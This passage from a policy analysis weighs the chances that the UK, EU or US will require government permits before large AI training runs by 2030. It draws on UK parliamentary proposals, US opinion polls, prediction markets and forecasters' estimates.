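Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a much stronger measure on September 8, 2026. The Artificial Superintelligence Bill would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the UK. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking Burnham to back it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government said it didn't support the bill, which was scheduled for a second reading on November 13. A backbencher's bill rarely becomes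 law without government support, because ministers control most of the Commons timetable. The bill also wouldn't create a training permit, because developers could start large runs that would produce less capable systems without approval, and nobody could get approval for a run that would produce superintelligence.

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) six days later. According to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026), the report's 20 recommendations would require developers to carry out due diligence. This would make companies look for risks to people's rights without making them wait for a regulator's approval.

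*Guardrails for growth*, published on November 18, deals more directly with training. It identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment and weak controls on training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release. The MPs recommend new legislation, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. A bill based on their report could therefore regulate training, but probably through safety and containment duties, which would resemble California's vetoed SB 1047 more than a permit requirement.

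### Why Britain could act quickly and hasn't

A British government with a Commons majority can pass almost any law it wants. Labour won a majority of 174 seats in 2024. The Lords can delay most bills by about a year but can't block them for good, and there is no president to veto them. In April 2025, Parliament met on a Saturday and passed a law in a single day to let the government take control of British Steel's blast furnaces.

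Complicated regulation takes longer. The Online Safety Act, which covers social media and search companies, took 19 months to get through Parliament, and its first major duties took effect 17 months later. A law requiring training permits could be simpler, since it would apply to very few companies. If ministers introduced a bill in 2027, it could plausibly pass in under a year. They have until the next general election, which is due by the summer of 2029.

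There has been no such law so far because ministers don't want one or can't agree on one. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to decide how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. In a June debate in the Lords, a peer attributed the hesitation to fear of impeding growth, with Europe as the cautionary example (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

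It is also unclear what a British permit would achieve. Narayan told MPs in July that the United States has 75 percent of the world's data center capacity and that Britain "barely features," according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). The government isn't trying to build its own frontier language model and depends on American ones. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, noted at the same hearing that Washington had recently delayed British access to some of them. Ministers therefore have a reason to avoid a quarrel with the companies that make these models or with the Trump administration.

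Because few training runs take place in Britain, requiring permits there would do little to slow AI worldwide and would place little burden on the country. The requirement might come to matter more, since Narayan said he had negotiated for 100,000 AI chips to come to the UK. If they were all in one place, they could complete the 10^27 FLOP run in about a year.

### The chances, and the effect on American runs

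The EU has about a 1 percent chance of enacting a training permit before 2030. It already has a regulator, a threshold and a notification duty that a permit could build on. But the Commission has not proposed one, the most recent amendments loosened the AI Act, and the legislative timetable leaves little time to enact a permit if the EU changes its position late.

The chance that Britain will require permits is higher, at perhaps 3 percent. A frightened government could pass a law in months, and Burnham already describes the danger in terms that would justify such a law. But he has chosen diplomacy and voluntary testing, and the parliamentary proposals with the most support would impose duties other than permits. Most of the 3 percent comes from the possibility of a serious accident or a sharp advance in self-improving AI.

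Neither the EU nor the UK can currently require a developer in the United States to wait before training. But if the EU banned the sale of models trained without its approval, an American company would have to apply before starting a run or do without European customers for a while. In 2024, Meta withheld an image-processing model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. A European permit requirement would therefore slow an American run only if the developer valued European sales more than the time it would lose.

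Britain has a smaller market than the EU, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Parliament could require British companies to get approval even for training abroad. This might delay a run that depended on DeepMind's London staff, at least until Google moved the work to its American teams. The requirement would not affect OpenAI or Anthropic unless Britain also restricted sales, and the UK would find it harder than the EU to make them accept months of delay in exchange for access to its customers.

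## What polls say and how far they predict law

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and large majorities want powerful models tested before release. But pollsters have rarely asked whether developers should need approval before training, and American majorities often don't get the laws they want.

### How fast people want AI to go

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls. Across the polls, 55 to 77 percent of respondents thought AI was moving too fast or wanted companies to slow down or stop.

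| Pollster | Dates (2026) | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov | October 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | 71% too quickly |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast |
| Quinnipiac | September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated," keep the current pace, or move faster? | 47% slow down, 30% stop |
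| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | Should companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 43% slow down, 12% stop |
| Fox News | January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" moving too quickly, too slowly or about right? | 59% too quickly |

Quinnipiac and CBS polled about a week apart, so events probably explain little of the 22-point gap between them. Quinnipiac's question included a reason to slow down, so choosing the current pace in effect meant declining to wait for a safety evaluation. Only 14 percent chose it, compared with 37 percent in the CBS poll, which offered no such reason.

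AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, recruits its panel by random sampling. Its poll found that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while a little under half said the same about competing with China (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

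Some of this worry has little to do with the largest models. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the AP that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, asked 1,000 registered voters in late September about superintelligence, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58 percent opposed companies building it and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

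General feelings about AI are less negative and can change quickly. *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026), an October 1–5 survey by the progressive group Navigator Research, found that 46 percent viewed AI favorably and 45 percent unfavorably, compared with 42 and 51 percent a month earlier.

### Rules in general and testing before release

Large majorities favor AI regulation when pollsters ask about it in broad terms. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted on September 15–16 with no named sponsor, 76 percent chose safety and 12 percent chose innovation when asked, "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" A Harris poll for a Harvard research center found that 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). In an earlier Fox News poll, 77 percent said it was extremely or very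 urgent for the government to address AI regulation. Legislators can reasonably conclude that doing nothing is unpopular, but not which law voters want, since a voter who gave all three answers could be content with either the FRONTIER Act or the Sanders-Casar ban.

Questions about testing models before release are more specific, and the majorities are almost as large. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a nonprofit that advocates a cautious approach to AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11. It found that 68 percent preferred a "formal review process" before wide release, while 20 percent preferred relying mainly on companies' own tests (wording quoted in Harici's *Bipartisan majority of US voters back strict government reviews for advanced AI*). AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) adds that 65 percent wanted government review to be compulsory and 22 percent wanted it to be voluntary,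 as it is under the White House framework.

Other pollsters found even more support. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89 percent of adults backed independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, which is a testing requirement. In the same poll, 80 percent would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk, which is closer to a stop order.

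Researchers at the University of Maryland asked about a policy much closer to release approval. Respondents first read a briefing explaining that an AI program that failed its tests "would not be approved for general use" (quoted by Voice of the People). In 2024, 81 percent supported the idea, and support has barely changed since. But the question was about programs that make decisions, not the large general-purpose models that a training permit would cover.

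Adding government approval to a proposal doesn't seem to reduce support for it much. In an earlier AIPI poll, 73 percent chose safety standards combined with approval from a government board before deployment, and 7 percent chose no regulation (Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*). In the June 2026 survey, 78 percent chose a mandatory standards option that did not mention approval, and 8 percent chose no regulation.

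### Approval before training

Five survey questions come closer to a training permit, but none of them describes one.

- **The Sanders-Casar proposal.** Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about it in September. They supported it by 68 percent to 25, and 63 percent of Republicans were in favor, Common Dreams reports. The question covered both the pause and the ban, so the result can't show how many people wanted only one of them. It also doesn't show whether supporters wanted companies to need a charter once the pause ended.
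- **A British license.** YouGov surveyed 2,344 UK adults on January 16–17, 2025, for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. In ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 71 percent supported a licensing regime and 76 percent supported monitoring large computing clusters. ControlAI's summary doesn't specify whether a company would need the license before training or only before release.
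- **Restrictions on training.** In an AIPI poll taken while the EU was still debating its AI Act, 75 percent said the government should restrict what companies can do "when training AI models" (AI Policy Institute's *Poll*). A restriction could be a permit, but it could also be a rule about copyrighted data.
- **Proof of control.** AIPI's June 2026 survey found that 82 percent agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. The statement set a condition on building a model, as a permit would, but left open who would decide whether a company had met it.
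- **Stopping until evaluation.** The 30 percent in Quinnipiac's poll who wanted companies to stop also wanted safety evaluated before development went further. Quinnipiac didn't ask whether the government should have to give its consent.

Pollsters would learn more by asking people to choose between approval before training and approval before release, because legislators who want an approval system face the same choice. A majority would probably support training permits if asked about them alone, but release approval might well be more popular if people had to choose.

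The British evidence is no clearer than the American evidence. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, based on a YouGov survey of 2,911 adults and five focus groups, concludes that the country "isn't asking anyone to stop." Someone who doesn't want companies to stop could still want licenses, since a license lets approved companies continue.

EU surveys have focused on other issues. In a 2024 Eurobarometer survey for the European Commission, 84 percent of Europeans thought AI in the workplace needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. This shows support for rules about employers, but it is almost no guide to opinion on training runs.

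### How wording changes the answers

Support for a policy can fall from a majority to a small minority when a poll changes the alternative. AIPI asked about a ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe. When the only other choice was no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban and 17 percent chose no regulation. When the other choice was mandatory safety standards, 21 percent chose the ban and 66 percent chose the standards.

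The 68 percent who supported the Sanders-Casar proposal could only support or oppose it, whereas members of Congress can choose a testing bill or the FRONTIER Act instead. A permit requirement is milder than a ban and would probably get more than 21 percent support, but it would compete with the same kinds of alternatives.

Support for slowing AI development depends partly on whether a poll offers the option of keeping the current pace. AI Impacts compared several older surveys, including one by Public First in which 33 percent wanted to slow development, 39 percent wanted to continue at around the same pace and 11 percent wanted to accelerate. When Data for Progress asked people to choose between a message for slowing down and one against it, 56 percent agreed with slowing down.

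In two polls, most voters favored caution on AI even when asked about competition with China. Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters on April 3–7, 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead, and that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. A year earlier, most of the firm's respondents had also supported keeping that lead, so voters aren't indifferent to the competition. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favored careful development and two in ten favored rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

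The wording of some poll questions makes caution easy to choose. In a 2024 AIPI poll reported by Time, 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach over being first. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so respondents could choose it for national security reasons. An opponent of permits would describe American companies waiting months for approval while Chinese companies kept training, and a question worded that way might get a different answer.

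Telling poll respondents that regulation could slow AI development has mixed effects on their support for it. In a poll by the advocacy group Demand Progress, 79 percent wanted companies to prove that their systems were safe before release, but only 57 percent wanted more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress" (Demand Progress' *Ted Cruz and Big Tech Want to Move Fast and Break People*). Gallup also mentioned slower development and still found 80 percent in favor of rules for safety and data security. But Gallup asked about maintaining rules, which sounds like less of a change than adding oversight.

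Slower progress is also an abstract downside. In Navigator's survey, 67 percent found the prospect of medical advances from AI appealing. Pollsters could learn more by asking whether people would accept a delay in new treatments.

It matters whether a poll question names who would decide, because a permit gives officials a lot of discretion. In AIPI's June survey, respondents preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 percent to 24, a smaller margin than for mandatory standards over no regulation. In May, CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reported that majorities in every age group lacked confidence in government policy on AI. AP-NORC found that 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well. The Harris question avoided this problem by specifying a bipartisan agency, but a real permit office would answer to a president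 from one party.

Many people also have no firm opinion. In the September likely-voter survey, which offered "not sure" as an answer, 19 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, 52 percent disapproved, and 29 percent were not sure. AP-NORC found 31 percent approval and 67 percent disapproval later that month, with almost nobody undecided.

### Whether the sponsor matters

Polls from advocacy groups don't consistently show more support for regulation than polls from neutral organizations. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September survey of 1,502 registered voters, commissioned by an organization founded by Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act. Half of the respondents said AI was moving too fast, a smaller share than in AP-NORC's poll. AIPI found 71 percent support for mandatory testing before release, while Verasight found 89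 percent support for independent review.

Poll results differ more on stopping AI development. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tight limits on AI, reported in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* that 64 percent of respondents wanted an "immediate pause" until advanced AI was proven safe. Far fewer chose to stop in the Quinnipiac and CBS polls, which also offered the option of slowing down.

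The format of the question may explain another gap, between AIPI's 82 percent and Bryson Gillette's 58 percent. AIPI asked people whether they agreed with a statement, and some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. Bryson Gillette's figure is probably a safer guide to opposition to superintelligence, although its question didn't include AIPI's exception for systems that companies can control.

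Sampling also affects the results. AIPI recruited people who had volunteered for online panels, and found that concern about AI rose from 41 percent among voters under 35 to 73 percent among those 65 and older. AP-NORC found the opposite, with people under 30 more worried than people over 60. The two organizations asked different questions, but Pew Research Center has found that volunteer panels are especially unreliable for young adults, so AP-NORC's result deserves more trust. The research review *What does the public think about AI* also warns that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing.

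Sponsors have more influence over which questions get asked. Organizations with a political position asked four of the five questions closest to a training permit. Quinnipiac asked the fifth, which is among the least specific.

### From majorities to laws

In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) checked whether 1,779 proposed US policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002 happened within four years of the poll. Changes favored by about 80 percent of the public happened about 43 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for changes favored by narrow majorities.

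43 percent would be far too high an estimate for a training permit, even though the period is similar, with a little over three years left before 2030. Nobody has shown that 80 percent of Americans want a permit, and a law on testing or release would satisfy much of the same public demand. The data also include many changes that were easier than creating a new approval system.

Gilens and Page also found that ordinary citizens' preferences had almost no independent influence on policy after accounting for what affluent people and organized interest groups wanted. Other researchers have disputed this, partly because middle-income and affluent Americans agree on most issues. If Gilens and Page are right, permits look less likely, because the best-organized interest group on this issue is the AI industry, and its members have asked for narrower laws.

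Gun control shows that a very popular proposal can fail. After the Sandy Hook school shooting in 2012, around 90 percent of Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers. A Senate amendment to extend the checks got 54 votes in April 2013, six short of the 60 it needed. Congress didn't pass a significant gun law until 2022, after another school massacre in Uvalde, Texas. That law added checks on buyers under 21 but didn't require checks on all sales.

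Majorities get their way more often when they want to prevent something. Only 16 percent of voters in AIPI's June survey would bar states from regulating AI. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues explain in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that the ban the Senate removed from the 2025 budget bill would have denied states with AI laws access to $500 million in federal funding for broadband and AI infrastructure. Policy matched public opinion in that case, but opponents of the ban only had to block it, while supporters of a training permit have to pass a bill.

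Legislators also pay more attention to opinions that decide votes. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) compared state laws with public opinion on 39 policies. The laws matched majority opinion only about half the time, but more often on issues that got a lot of public attention.

AI hasn't been one of the issues voters care about most. In the poll for Bores's organization, it came last on a list of 13. Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked it 29th of 39 in January, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year. In July, Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reported that threats to democracy, the economy, immigration and healthcare accounted for 84 percent of likely voters' answers about their top issue. Some people who chose the economy may have been thinking partly of AI and jobs.

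AI's political importance could keep growing, and 74 percent of AIPI's respondents expected it to. In Navigator's October survey, 44 percent trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 20 percent on immigration. Both parties therefore have a reason to compete for these voters, perhaps by offering stronger rules.

So far, ambitious politicians have been cautious about limiting AI development itself. In August, before Sanders announced his bill, reporters asked likely Democratic presidential candidates about his call for a pause. According to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff declined to comment on halting the technology and pointed instead to her data center moratorium. Ro Khanna supported a pause on building data centers in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin.

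### Votes on data centers

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count that Political Wire cites in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

These results are stronger evidence of opposition than a survey, because people had to turn out and their votes had consequences. They also show that people will vote against the AI industry's interests when they expect to be harmed themselves. But they are weak evidence about training permits, because opponents mainly cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. In a national poll reported by RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, 18 percent named water as their main concern about data centers,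 18 percent energy, and 14 percent negative views of AI itself.

AIPI's June survey suggests AI policy matters to some opponents of local data centers. Given a choice between banning local data centers and allowing them with no AI rules, 57 percent chose the ban, but only 38 percent chose it when the alternative was a data center whose AI systems had to meet safety, security and transparency rules. However, that alternative also included job protections such as worker retraining, which may have appealed to some people with little interest in AI safety.

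The places that voted weren't a random sample of the country either. Measures reach the ballot where a data center is planned or residents have organized against one. A town that rejects a data center can expect the company to build somewhere else, so its voters give up some tax revenue and jobs without deciding whether the country should train fewer large models.

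## What prediction markets and forecasters say

Forecasters have estimated the odds of AI licensing since the day after Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023. None of the open questions appears to match the four-part test. Many would resolve yes on a much weaker law than the test requires, some have few participants, and almost every available price predates the November 2026 midterms.

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually a dollar, if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents implies a chance of roughly 20 percent. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, while Manifold mainly uses a play currency called mana (Ṁ). On Metaculus, forecasters submit probabilities instead of trading, and the site combines them.

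### The question that came closest

The question closest to a training permit was Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023), which opened on May 17, 2023, and covered the period before 2026. According to its background text, which Manifold's question of the same title reproduces, US law did not require "any license or permit before training large AI models." A yes resolution therefore seems to have required approval before training, which meets the first three conditions of the test. The question fails the fourth because a license requirement in California alone would have been enough.

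In October 2024, a month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, 43 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 10 percent chance, with a range of 5 to 15 percent, that the United States or California would introduce a license by the question's deadline. By late 2025 the forecast was 0.1 percent. Neither did, so the question resolved no.

Manifold's copy of the question was at 24 percent in September 2024 and had fallen only to 21 percent by June 2025, with 20 traders. If 24 percent was right at first and the chance per month stayed the same, the price should have fallen to about 11 percent by June, because more than half the time before the deadline had passed.

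### Manifold's markets for 2028 and 2030

Manifold's *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models* has by far the highest probability of any question about licensing, at 44 percent by 2028 as of April 2026. It is based on Muehlhauser's 2023 proposal and resolves yes if the United States "creates a policy" requiring a license to develop models above some threshold of capability or compute.

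A training permit would count for the Manifold question, but a much weaker requirement might too. If the FRONTIER Act became law, the Manifold staff who resolve the question would have to decide whether filing the act's disclosure statement amounts to getting a license. A presidential order might also count as a "policy."

Other Manifold prices are hard to reconcile with this one. In February 2026, when the license market was at 49 percent, Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025* listed a related market that put the chance of an AI regulator modeled on the FDA by the end of 2027 at only 16 percent. The two prices don't strictly contradict each other, because an existing department could issue licenses, but it would be surprising if most of the likely ways to introduce licensing didn't involve a regulator like the FDA.

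Manifold also has a market on whether laws or regulations will make it "prohibitively difficult" to develop AI models in the United States by 2030. It stood at 21 percent in January 2025 and 20 percent in April 2026. The market is an imperfect measure of the chance of a permit requirement, because a ban or a moratorium on data centers could resolve it yes without any permit, and a permit that companies routinely obtained would leave it at no.

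Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* is the closest match to the 2030 deadline, and it traded at 66 percent for a law before January 1, 2030. The question covers safety evaluations or licensing that could in principle stop a company from training or deploying a model. Compulsory testing before release would count, as would an executive order that survived the first 100 days of a president from the other party.

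### Real-money markets on an AI law in 2026

Polymarket and Kalshi have run contracts on whether some kind of federal AI law would pass in 2026. Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027* pays out if the president signs a bill with at least one of four provisions: a ban on creating or releasing particular systems, limits on how companies train them, limits on their use, or a requirement for human oversight. A training permit would very probably count, but so would a law that merely required a person to supervise some AI systems. Read literally, the rules exclude a bill that Congress passes over a veto, because they refer to one "signed into federal law."

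The Polymarket price fell from 28 percent in mid-May to 9 percent by June 3, the day after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027*.

Kalshi's contract is similar to Polymarket's, but it also counts limits on Americans' use of language models from other countries and on sales of American models abroad. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026* shows Kalshi's contract at 32 percent in March, and ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026* shows it at 17 percent on June 3. Polymarket's was at 9 percent that day, and Kalshi's extra clause might explain part of the difference.

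A law requiring training permits would count under either contract if the president signed it in 2026, so these prices were upper limits on the chance of such a law that year. They give almost no information about 2027 to 2029.

### Metaculus on testing and release

Metaculus forecasters give lower odds to stronger government powers over AI. In September 2025, they gave a 35 percent chance that the federal government would mandate safety checks for AI models before January 20, 2029, according to the related questions listed on Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025). Two months later, Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power on the deployment* (2025) gave a 10 percent chance of such a veto before 2028. The earlier deadline explains some of the difference, but much of it is probably because giving officials veto power is harder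 than mandating safety checks.

A government could veto deployment by withholding release approval or issuing a stop order. A requirement for approval before training should be even less likely than such a veto. Both forecasts were made before the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

The question with the most participants is also one of the broadest. In July 2026, the 820 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* put the chance of a new requirement that year at 21 percent. According to Manifold's copy of the question, a duty to report incidents would count if it depended on a model's general capability, even though developers could meet that duty without a permit.

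No site appears to have a question on a British or European training permit. The closest is a related question listed on the Metaculus page for *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity*. Its forecast is a 30 percent chance that the US or the EU would restrict data centers' use of the power grid before September 2026, so a rule about electricity would resolve it yes.

The table shows the latest prices and the weaker measures that could produce a yes.

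| Question | Latest price | Participation | What could resolve it yes without a training permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: license to train, US or California, before 2026 | 0.1%, late 2025 | 47 forecasters | A license in California alone |
| Manifold: license to develop, by 2028 | 44%, April 2026 | 22 traders, Ṁ663 | Possibly a registration form |
| Manifold: prohibitive rules, by 2030 | 20%, April 2026 | Not listed | A ban or construction moratorium |
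| Manifold: evaluation or licensing in force before 2030 | 66%, December 2025 | 4 traders, Ṁ121 | Testing before release |
| Polymarket contract: AI safety bill before 2027 | 9%, June 2026 | About $99,000 | A human-oversight rule |
| Kalshi contract: AI regulation before 2027 | 17%, June 2026 | About $7,100 | A limit on one use of chatbots |
| Metaculus: safety checks before January 20, 2029 | 35%, September 2025 | 104 forecasters | Compulsory testing |
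| Metaculus: veto over deployment before 2028 | 10%, November 2025 | 72 forecasters | Release approval |
| Metaculus: safety statute or order in 2026 | 21%, July 2026 | 820 forecasters | Incident reporting |

### Why the prices can be far from the true odds

Manifold's license market is thinly traded, and a market price is informative only if people who disagree with it trade. Between February and April 2026, total trading since the market opened rose from Ṁ563 to Ṁ663, and the price fell from 49 to 44 percent. A new user gets Ṁ1,000 for signing up, which is more than that total.

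Manifold's market on a national law had only four traders, so obvious errors went uncorrected. It gave a 69 percent chance of a law before 2029 and 66 percent before 2030, which cannot both be right, because any law in force before 2029 is also in force before 2030. In mid-December 2025 it still gave a 34 percent chance of a law being in force by January 1. A trader who bet on no at that price could have made a profit of about 50 percent in two weeks.

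Real-money prediction markets are still unreliable when little money is traded. Orrery's *The market moved* reports that Polymarket's AI safety contract fell seven points in one day in May, with a trading volume of $151.51. Kalshi's similar contract had $31 of trading on June 3.

Manifold's users bet with mana, a play currency they can't cash out, so they have less reason to research an obscure question or return to it when the news changes. Manifold says on its site that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. That average may be right, but it includes many markets with more traders and nearer deadlines than these.

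Market prices for unlikely events with distant deadlines can stay too high for years, and they tend to correct only as the deadline approaches. Suppose a permit contract for the end of 2029 costs 10 cents and the true chance is 3 percent. A trader who knows this can buy "no" for 90 cents, with a 97 percent chance of collecting a dollar in three years. The expected return is about 2.5 percent a year before fees. Unless the site pays interest on the stake, a savings account could easily do better, so the trader has little reason to push the price down.

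In May 2026, Kalshi had a contract on whether Trump would order a federal review of AI models before their public release. The price for an order by January 2027 rose from 37 to 66 percent on May 5 and fell to 48 percent the next day, according to Octagon's *Will Trump order pre-release federal review of AI models* (2026). Octagon cites the same news, voluntary testing agreements with three companies, as a reason for both moves, which does little to explain why the price changed direction.

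Trump's June order made review voluntary, and it evidently didn't settle Polymarket's version with a July 31 deadline, which was still trading at 59 cents in late June, according to Orrery. The contract remained unsettled even though Liu (2026), in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, describes the order as the first federal review framework for frontier models, which seems to support a yes. The Defiant's *Polymarket Stalls on BTC Reserve Market Despite Trump's Executive Order* explains that bitcoin traders had a similar surprise in 2025, when Trump ordered the creation of a national bitcoin reserve but Polymarket's rules didn't count bitcoin that the government had confiscated.

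A market on training permits would have the same problem with the Sanders-Casar bill, which requires a charter for the company instead of approval for each run. Whoever writes the question would need to decide in advance whether a charter counts as a permit.

### How past forecasts turned out

Several broader questions about American regulation closed at the end of 2025, and the outcome each time was no new federal law:

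- Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025* records that Polymarket's contract resolved no.
- The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* ended with a forecast of 1 percent.
- Metaculus resolved its question on limits to the computing capacity that a company may own as no.
- Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* was at one cent that December. A new law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, had not settled it.

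A forecast of 1 percent a few weeks before the deadline takes little skill, so earlier prices are a better test. In September 2024, Manifold's market gave a 45 percent chance that the US would regulate AI development by the end of 2025. The market covered rules meant to reduce the risks of AI, and no new federal rule of that kind followed. Metaculus forecasters gave a training license a much lower chance, 10 percent, and they weren't necessarily wrong just because it didn't happen.

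These results also provide fewer independent tests than the number of questions suggests. One broad federal law could have resolved most of the questions "yes", so Congress's inaction in a single year led to nearly all of the "no" resolutions.

Forecasters have also underestimated the chance of regulation. In the spring of 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a workshop with about 20 forecasters and specialists, five or six of whom answered each question on average. They gave a 15 percent chance that the US government would require companies to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden ordered this in October 2023. The participants may have been thinking mainly of Congress, although a president can act alone.

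The forecasters also thought stronger measures were unlikely, and put the chance of limits on computing capacity by 2027 at 15 percent. They gave limits on training compute by 2025 a 10 percent chance, rising to 30 percent if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first. They defined this loosely as a disaster that led at least one senior official in a major power to voice concern publicly.

### A forecast from after the midterms

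The Swift Centre, a forecasting organization, appears to have produced the only published forecast that takes account of the Democratic victory. Its panel estimated a 19 percent chance that deliberate slowing would delay TED-AI by at least a year. TED-AI means systems at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Oscar published the results in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* on December 8, 2026.

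The 19 percent estimate includes voluntary slowdowns and has no 2030 deadline, so it could be right even if no government ever required a training permit. A permit requirement could also pass the four-part test but cause a delay of less than a year.

Four of the eight panelists put the chance that the US government would impose a delay of at least a month at 25 to 30 percent, and the other four put it at 55 to 70 percent. The four who gave the lower chances tended to expect very capable AI sooner, which leaves less time for the government to act. Even the panelists who gave the higher chances weren't necessarily very confident that the government would require a permit, because a stop order like the Commerce letter of June 2026 could also cause a delay of that length if it affected a model still in development.

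The panelists thought that longer delays would need government intervention, perhaps after a catastrophe. They disagreed about how quickly China would catch up if only the United States slowed down, and about the chance of an agreement between the two countries. They thought state governments were more likely than the federal government to try to slow AI, but less able to cause a major delay.

AI systems could supply the missing forecast of a permit requirement. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and they will answer questions that no market has listed. But in a test about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which matter here because most of the uncertainty is about what Congress would do if something else happened first. Alexander also notes that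 human and AI forecasters have kept underestimating AI progress. If they still are, they may underestimate the alarm that could lead to a permit requirement.

### What a yearly chance adds up to

A simple estimate uses the same chance of enactment for each year from 2027 to 2029. If that chance is 5 percent, the chance of at least one enactment over the three years is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14 percent. If it is 10 percent, the total is about 27 percent.

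The same arithmetic can turn a market price into a yearly rate. If "by 2028" means before January 1, 2028, Manifold's 44 percent in April 2026 implies a chance of nearly 30 percent a year. That is very hard to believe for a strict training permit, given how little progress the Sanders-Casar bill has made. Metaculus gives a 39.9 percent chance that the United States will limit companies' computing capacity before 2050, which works out to only about 2 percent a year, or 6 percent over three years.

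A constant rate is easy to calculate with, but it doesn't account for political change. A permit law would have different odds under Trump than under a successor in 2029. The formula also doesn't determine whether 1 percent or 10 percent a year is the right starting estimate.

### The American estimate as a chain

Another way to estimate the chance of enactment is to break it into four steps and multiply their probabilities, where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The numbers below are illustrative judgments.

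| Step, before 2030 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both chambers pass a major AI law | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| The president signs it or Congress overrides a veto | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| The law requires government approval | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| The approval applies before training | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| **All four** | **0.08%** | **1.1%** | **4.8%** |

The high value for the first step is based on Democrats finding the Republican votes they need in the Senate, which looks achievable for a law on testing. The low value is based more on Congress's record on social media.

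The low value for the second step gives more weight to a veto that Congress fails to override. The high value allows for the possibility that Trump signs a moderate law or a new president signs one in 2029.

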